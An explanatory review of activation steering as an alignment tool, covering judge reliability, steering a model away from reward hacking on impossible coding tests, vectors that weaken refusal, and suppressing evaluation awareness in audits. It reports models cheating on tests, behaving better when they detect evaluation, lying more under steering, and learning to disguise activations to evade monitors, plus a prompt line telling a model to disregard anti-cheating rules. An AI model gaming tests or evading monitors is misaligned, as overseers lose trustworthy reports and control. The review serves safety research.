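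Jafari and colleagues checked the evaluation of MetaSteer by having three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, score the same outputs. Agreement between the models was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 across all methods, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Agreement was lower within most methods. It was 0.83 for LoRA, 0.71 for difference in means, 0.65 for prompting and 0.33 for DPO, the training method MetaSteer uses. The overall figure can be higher than most because it includes large differences between methods, which are easy to agree on. Jafari and colleagues suggest that DPO outputs express concepts more subtly. If so, judges are least reliable on the steering people would probably want most, where the behavior blends naturally into the answer.

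The judges mostly agreed on which methods were better, but one consistently scored more leniently, including on DPO and prompting. A ranking of methods is therefore more reliable than a score such as 1.5, and comparing scores from different judges is risky.

Judges do very well on some clear-cut behaviors. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o and a human agreed on 248 of 250 labels for refusals, and both disagreements were about whether a refusal was partial or full. Flattery is less clear-cut, because the same compliment can be honest about one essay and flattering about another.

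### Risks without direct evidence

A search over steering vectors could also favor vectors that make answers longer, if the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Reward models sometimes do this, so the risk is plausible, but researchers don't seem to have shown that it happens in these searches. Comparing scores among answers of similar length would be an easy way to check.

Jafari and colleagues raise the further possibility that a judge favors text typical of its own model family. Because GPT-4o-mini both writes AxBench's training responses and scores the results, part of a vector's score could come from copying that model's style. The size of this effect is unknown.

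More intensive searches would probably make all these problems worse. Most current methods use a judge to choose among perhaps a dozen strengths, so they have few chances to find an unusual flaw. A system that tried thousands of vectors and kept the one the judge scored highest would have many more chances.

### Tests that are harder to satisfy by accident

The easiest remedy is to run the final test with a different judge from the one used to choose the vector or strength. This catches quirks of one judge model, but not flaws in the rubric. If the rubric covers only topic, a second judge will probably accept the same irrelevant or false answers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* compares its scores with those of two other judges and adds several hundred manual checks.

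Human ratings are better evidence, but the raters' instructions matter. In the study by Xenos and colleagues, 23 people rated 296 answers. Their ratings ranked five methods in the same order as the judge but agreed with it much less on individual answers. The rank correlation was about 0.55 for both concept and instruction. It was 0.19 for fluency, partly because people gave 77% of answers the top fluency rating.

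The raters also had to ignore whether a concept belonged in the answer. Without that instruction, people consistently marked down out-of-place insertions. The instruction makes sense for checking whether people and the judge apply the same rubric, but it excludes the complaint an ordinary user would be most likely to make. To test the intent, researchers could show the answers to the person who wrote the description and ask which ones they would accept.

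If a random vector of the same length scores about as well as the edit, the judge is probably responding to disruption in general. A random-vector control would therefore help with the degenerate "corrigible" answer, but it can't show whether an edit produced frankness or curtness, because a random vector is unlikely to produce either. Comparing the edit with a vector for a similar but unwanted trait would be more informative.

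Tests of related behavior are probably the most useful addition for a request like "be less flattering". *AutoLexSteer* (2026) tests vectors for two behaviors, refusing and correcting users instead of flattering them. It uses 120 prompts per behavior where that behavior is appropriate, and another 100 where neither is, so a high score on those 100 means that the model refuses or disagrees too much. A good vector should raise scores on the first kind of prompt and keep them low on the second. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.46 out of 2 for refusing and 0.39 for correcting where they were appropriate, and 0.08 and 0.12 where they weren't.

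A test of whether a vector reduces flattery should also include prompts that ask the model to evaluate work deserving praise. Suppose one vector makes a model criticize 90% of weak essays and 60% of strong ones, while another makes it criticize 75% and 10%. The first vector would score higher on a test of weak essays alone. The second is better when judged by the difference between the two rates, which is 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the first.

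The strictest tests measure what the model does instead of how its text sounds. In the MetaSteer study's money games, for example, the result is an offer or a decision, so no judge has to rate the wording. MetaSteer did well on AxBench but only a little better than chance in the games. To test a vector meant to reduce flattery, researchers could have the steered model grade essays that teachers have already graded. If the vector only removed compliments, the grades would still be inflated, and if it made the model harsh, good essays would get grades that were too low.

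## The case for and against using these interventions in alignment

Activation edits have three possible uses in alignment. A company could steer a released model, for example to stop it cheating on coding tasks. Testers could steer a model before release to see how it behaves when it no longer treats the situation as a test. Developers could also steer a model during training to influence what it learns. The three uses need different evidence because a bad edit in a released model affects every user, while one in a test mainly misleads the testers.

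### What steering offers

An edit's strength is a number that anyone running the model can raise or lower. Prompts don't offer this. *DIAL* (2026), which trains a network to control how closely a model follows an instruction, found that asking a model to follow one "at level 1.5" doesn't give fine control. But behavior doesn't always change smoothly with an edit's strength. Failure-First analyzed the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests, and describes features that promote forbidden actions at low activity and suppress them at high activity. Strengthening an edit to such a feature could reverse its effect.

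Setting an edit's strength to zero restores the original model, so a mistaken edit is quick to stop. But this doesn't undo anything an agent did while steered, and text written under steering stays in the conversation and influences later answers. If a model's weights are public, anyone who runs it can leave the edit out.

Because the weights stay fixed, one copy of a model can serve many purposes with different edits to its activations. But safety tests of the original model don't apply to the steered model, because it computes different activations. Its refusals can change even when the steering vector has nothing to do with refusing.

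An activation edit leaves no instruction in the prompt for a user to override, but it also leaves nothing for the user to read. This caused trouble for Anthropic in June 2026. The original system card for Claude Fable 5, as quoted by Willison (2026), listed steering vectors among the methods that might limit the model's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models, without the user being told. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics objected that users should be told when a tool won't do what they ask, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then made the safeguard visible, and its revised *System Card* (2026) describes a switch to an Opus model instead.

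Testers can also use steering to change an internal state that prompting may not affect. They can state in a prompt that a conversation is real, but a model that already classifies it as a likely test may treat the statement as more evidence of one.

In SteerScope's comparison, prompting gave strong effects with fewer side effects than any activation method. The argument for steering a deployed model is therefore strongest when a prompt works but might stop working.

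### Steering a model away from reward hacking

In October 2026, Meek and colleagues published a study of one such case. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest program can pass, and allowed it up to 120 turns. The model had cheated in 42 of the 103 transcripts they started with. They used 24 of those 42 to build vectors and 8 to choose settings, and put the tasks from the other 10 in the final test.

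A judge model, GLM-5, labeled sentences in the transcripts that moved toward a cheat and sentences that declined one, such as a decision to submit a correct program that would fail. Its cheating labels agreed fairly well with human ones (an F1 of 0.784). For each label, the researchers took the average activation of the labeled sentences in a transcript and subtracted the average for the rest of that transcript's reasoning. They averaged the results over transcripts and scaled them to length 1, which gave a hacking vector v_h and a declining vector v_d. The steering direction is

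u = (v_h − v_d) / ‖v_h − v_d‖.

Subtracting v_d helps because cheating and declining are both decisions about how to finish, and their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35. The shared part seems to track how close the model is to acting, and the subtraction removes it. Even after the subtraction, steering away from hacking still pushes the model somewhat toward wrapping up and submitting. A model that gave up early would look honest on impossible tasks, so Meek and colleagues also measured how often the model solved the original versions, which have correct tests.

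They compared u with the vectors they had trained on cheating and honest completions, and with a "rules vector". To build the rules vector, they put a page of rules against cheating in the prompt, then subtracted the model's activations during its other reasoning from its activations during reasoning that cited the rules.

### Adding a vector or capping it

Addition moves every token by the same amount. Capping sets a limit τ on how far an activation may point along the hacking direction v and removes only the excess:

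h' = h − max(0, h · v − τ) v

Suppose v = (1, 0) and τ = 2. Capping changes an activation of (5, 1) to (2, 1) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. Adding −3v would also change (5, 1) to (2, 1), but it would move (1, 1) to (−2, 1). The researchers favored capping partly because brief peaks along u predicted cheating better than the average level did. For the rules vector, they used a floor, which raises activations below a limit.

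The final test had 30 tasks, each run twice in its impossible form and twice in its original form, so each percentage comes from 60 runs. The numbers in the first column are caps, floors or strengths.

| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| u, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| u, capped at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
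| u, added at −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| u, added at −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Trained vector, capped at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Trained vector, added at 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Trained vector, added at 20 | 0% | 95% | 72% |
| Rules vector, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Rules vector, added at 16 | 3% | 83% | 68% |

Most of the interventions nearly eliminated cheating, and the drop from 27% is too large to be luck. The differences among the successful ones are less certain, because a result of 0 in 60 is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 4%. The rise in solved tasks from 75% to 82% is probably noise, because the same vector gave 77% at a slightly lower strength and 72% at a higher one.

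Capping showed no clear advantage over addition in task success, although it should in principle do less damage because it leaves the activations at some tokens unchanged. With u, the capped versions solved 72% to 77% of the original tasks, and the added versions solved 70% to 77%. With trained vectors, capping did worse, at 63% to 70% compared with 72% to 82% for addition.

The rules in the prompt worked about as well as most of the vectors, so the case for steering depends on whether it holds up better when someone attacks the prompt. Meek and colleagues added a line to the user's message telling the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests, which undid most of the improvement from the rules. But they didn't run the steered models with the same line, so the experiment doesn't show that steering is more robust. Wu and colleagues' test, in which users tell a model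 to ignore its system prompt, is more direct evidence for steering, though it used simpler rules.

The vectors also had some effect outside coding. On 309 written tasks that invite shortcuts, the model cheated 42% of the time without steering and 28% with u added at a higher strength. A vector trained with new honest completions reduced the cheating rate to 12%, or to 6% at a still higher strength. At that strength, 11% of answers were degenerate, up from 4%.

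In short stories where a character faces an awkward question, strong steering toward hacking raised the share of lies from 33% to 56%. Equally strong steering away from hacking lowered it only to 27%. In one story, about an exaggerated résumé, steering away from hacking raised the number of lies from 14 in 20 to 18 in 20. That increase could be chance, but a vector that reduces cheating on code isn't a general control for honesty.

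### Discussing a hack and committing to one

A model that writes "I could hard-code the expected output, but that would be cheating" has mentioned a hack and rejected it. If a judge labels that sentence as hacking, training will push the model away from the kind of reasoning that leads it to refuse. The first round of labels in the study included sentences in which the model only considered a hack, so Meek and colleagues trained their vectors only on sentences that the second round of judging had confirmed as commitments to cheat.

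Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, found a similar mismatch between models' internal signals and their actions. They fine-tuned models on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking data, then had them play a text game with shortcuts such as choosing an easy grader. The Qwen version trained on the most hacking data had the strongest hacking activations on average, but a version trained on a mixture exploited the game far more often, at a rate of 0.45.

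Hacking activations were still useful for predicting explicit exploits. For bad next actions in general, they improved average precision over the base rate by only 0.02. Adding the model's uncertainty and facts about its situation raised the gain to 0.16. Steering against the hacking direction reduced exploits in some of the mixed versions, but Wilhelm and Kao describe it as a probe, not a complete mitigation. An edit that switches on when a hacking signal is high could miss some exploits and interfere with harmless reasoning.

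### Changing one trait and weakening another

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured how vectors for traits such as openness affected the refusal of harmful requests in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Without prompts designed to trick the model, steering usually changed the share of harmful requests that succeeded by less than 15 percentage points. With simple prompt attacks, some vectors raised that share by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

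The name of a trait was a poor predictor of its effect on safety. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made attacks more successful, which seems natural because they make a model more compliant, but a vector for cooperating with other AI systems made attacks less successful. In five of the six models, the angle between a vector and the direction the model uses for refusing explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly vectors affected safety, but it explained almost nothing in the smallest model.

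The result suggests subtracting the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction. If refusal is the second coordinate, a vector of (3, −1) becomes (3, 0). Li and colleagues found that this consistently reduced the effect on attacks but didn't remove it entirely. The finding also matters for a request like "be less flattering". If adding a sycophancy vector weakens refusal, subtracting it may strengthen refusal, which could lead the model to turn down some harmless requests.

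These interventions can also damage safety properties other than refusal. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested properties including hallucination, sycophancy and commonsense morality, and found that steering one shifts others. Someone who tested only for invented facts could therefore reduce them without noticing that the model had become more flattering.

A vector can also affect behavior well beyond the task it came from. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) derived vectors by comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on unsafe examples from one narrow task. Steering the original model with such a vector produced harmful answers in all 16 categories tested, most of which were unrelated to the task. These answers contained fewer traces of the task than the fine-tuned copy's harmful answers did, which could make the cause harder to spot.

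Cao and colleagues' result shows that bad examples can have effects far beyond their subject. They started from deliberately unsafe training data, so the result doesn't mean that an ordinary request for a warmer tone will make a model dangerous. Still, a pipeline that generates contrasting examples automatically should check them for such effects, especially when one side of the contrast has to show bad behavior.

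### Steering in safety audits

Anthropic has used steering in its own tests since at least 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026), when researchers suppressed the features associated with being evaluated, the model showed misaligned behavior 8% of the time in one trial. Either Sonnet had behaved better because it recognized the tests, or the edit weakened its safety training in some other way.

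Internal analysis is a regular part of the audits described in the 2026 system cards. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used SAE features and other interpretability methods to investigate the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used natural language autoencoders in that audit and checked their findings with independent methods, including steering. One of the more concrete successes came from reading activations instead of changing them. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the autoencoders' explanations helped the researchers trace this to faulty training data.

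The system card for Claude Mythos Preview looked further into the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looked for this awareness in the model's activations, then studied what happened when it suppressed those activations. Oddly, steering with vectors for positive emotions increased destructive behavior, according to Failure-First.

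In June 2026, Anthropic reported similar work on Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. Anthropic measured "grader awareness", meaning internal signs that the model represents its work as something to be scored. This awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Steering against it changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments. This matters because a model may report its work differently when it writes for a grader than when it writes for a user.

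*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tested steering on a model whose deployment behavior was already known. The model had been trained to use type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, during evaluation but not during deployment. Adding a steering vector suppressed the model's awareness of the evaluation and made it act as if deployed. This is good evidence that steering can work, though awareness that researchers train into a model may be easier to suppress than awareness that develops by itself.

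Results on other models are less consistent. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models toward and away from test awareness and found that the effect on safety differed between models. According to a summary by gentic.news, a team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5 and found that vectors built from unrelated pairs of sentences shifted the model's behavior about as much as vectors for evaluation awareness did. If that result holds up, a figure like Sonnet's 8% can't be read as the model's true rate of misbehavior unless steering with unrelated vectors of the same length leaves the rate near zero.

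### States that no prompt can produce

Mishra and colleagues raise a different problem with steering-based tests, arguing that a steered model is almost certainly in an internal state that no prompt could have produced.

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, and they produce finitely many activations in a continuous space. Earlier work showed that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. Adding a steering vector moves an activation to a new point, and the probability that this point exactly matches another prompt's activation is zero. Mishra and colleagues prove this for random vectors and for differences in means. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, the steered run and the other prompt's run almost surely differ at the next.

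They also searched for matching prompts on three open models and found none with either of two methods. One was to work backward from steered activations, looking for tokens that could have produced them, and the other was to place example conversations before the question.

A failure under steering therefore doesn't show whether users could cause the same failure by typing, because the theorem only rules out prompts that match the steered activations exactly. If prompts could produce only whole numbers, for example, steering might turn 2 into 2.3, which no prompt produces, but the model might behave the same way at both values. The theorem would apply to that small edit as much as to a large one.

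Steering puts a model into states that ordinary prompts never produce. To show that a user can get around a refusal, a tester therefore needs a prompt that does it. An artificial state may still help show whether test awareness affects the model's behavior, much as a drug can reveal what a hormone does. If the steered model will be deployed, even a very large set of tests on the unsteered model can't replace tests with the edit switched on, because those tests would never reach the states the steered model will occupy.

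### Steering while a model learns

There is less evidence about steering during training. In the persona-vectors paper, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that tends to teach an unwanted trait, and added the vector for that trait during training. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the weights didn't have to change as much to fit the data. They removed the vector after training.

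By the same reasoning, if the more obvious approach is used and the model is steered away from cheating while the reward still favors it, training could change the weights to counteract the steering. The model might then look honest while the vector is applied and cheat more once it is removed.

Another option is to train a model on a steered model's output, but the subliminal-learning experiment suggests that this may copy side effects of the steering along with the intended behavior, even when the text shows no sign of them.

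Training a model against an internal monitor can also make the monitor unreliable. Meek and colleagues warn against this because capable models can learn to disguise their activations. If developers reward a model for low activity along a "hacking" direction, it could learn to cheat without using that direction, and the monitor would no longer detect the cheating.

### Other routes to adjustable control

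DIAL shows that an adjustable strength doesn't have to come from scaling a vector. For each next token, it takes the model's probabilities without an instruction, p₀, and with the instruction in the prompt, p₁. It combines them at a level α:

p_α ∝ p₀^(1−α) × p₁^α

At α = 1, this is ordinary prompting. Suppose the next word is either "yes" or "certainly", and the instruction to be brief raises the probability of "yes" from 20% to 80%. At α = 0.5 the probability is 50%, and at α = 2 it is about 98%. Computing these probabilities directly requires running the model twice for every token, so DIAL trains a small network to edit activations until a single run gives similar probabilities.

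DIAL is therefore an activation intervention too, and it leaves the model's weights fixed. Unlike most of the others, it learns what intermediate levels should look like, instead of learning one direction and leaving the user to scale it. On Gemma-2-9B, its average concept rating rose steadily from 0.20 at α = 0.5 to 1.42 at α = 2. The model ran at 96% to 99% of its normal speed with DIAL.

On new AxBench concepts, DIAL scored 1.036 alone and 1.218 when combined with a prompt, while prompting alone scored 1.060. DIAL alone did much worse than prompting on instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a given format. It satisfied all the instructions in 53.8% of prompts, compared with 72.8% for prompting and about 77% for the two combined. High DIAL levels can still make answers less coherent.

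For a request such as "be less flattering", DIAL has an advantage over a network trained only to add named concepts, because it learns from what the model does when given the whole instruction. But like PSR, it copies the instruction's unwanted effects, and higher levels will probably strengthen them.

A more radical alternative is to pretrain a model for control, as with Mancelle-3B, which has a separate control channel. Castillo and colleagues tested this channel by training another model to write text that would cancel the steering. The attacking model succeeded on 1 of the 33 concepts that a one-sentence description had steered, compared with 21 of 47 on a similar-sized model fine-tuned to follow concept instructions in its prompt.

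The fairest comparison was between smaller models with and without a control channel, trained on the same data with the same recipe. After attacks through the input, the 400-million-parameter version with the channel kept concept ratings of 1.25 to 1.50, while the best result from the version without it was 0.83. The channel itself therefore probably provides much of the protection.

The protection covers only text, though. Direct edits to the model's internals weakened the steering about as much as they weakened ordinary steering. The approach also needs a lot of compute, since labeling enough text for one pass through fresh data would take about half as much as the pretraining run itself. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for its closest baseline and 57.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with far more training. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with the closest baseline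 to repeated training data. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at the scale of a leading commercial model.

### What evidence would justify each use

For a deployed model, the developer should fix the vector and strength in advance, then compare the edit with a good prompt and with the two combined. The comparison should include users who try to override each one, which the reward-hacking study did not test. The developer should also repeat the full set of safety tests, including attacks, with the edit switched on, and tell users that the edit exists. A narrow problem such as cheating on code is a good place to start, because the developer can often use a program or a log of the agent's actions to confirm whether it cheated, whereas flattery is harder to verify.

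The standard for audits can be lower when a surprising result leads only to further investigation. Testers should compare each vector with several unrelated vectors of the same length, try a range of strengths, and practice on models whose hidden behavior they already know. A finding that also appears in realistic conversations without steering deserves much more confidence. Testers should be more cautious in interpreting an audit that finds nothing, since the vector may not have removed the model's awareness of the test.

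Steering during training needs the strongest evidence, because its effects remain after the steering vector is removed. Developers would have to train matched models with and without the vector, remove it, and compare the models on tasks unlike the training data. At least one of the monitors used in that comparison should not have been used in training.
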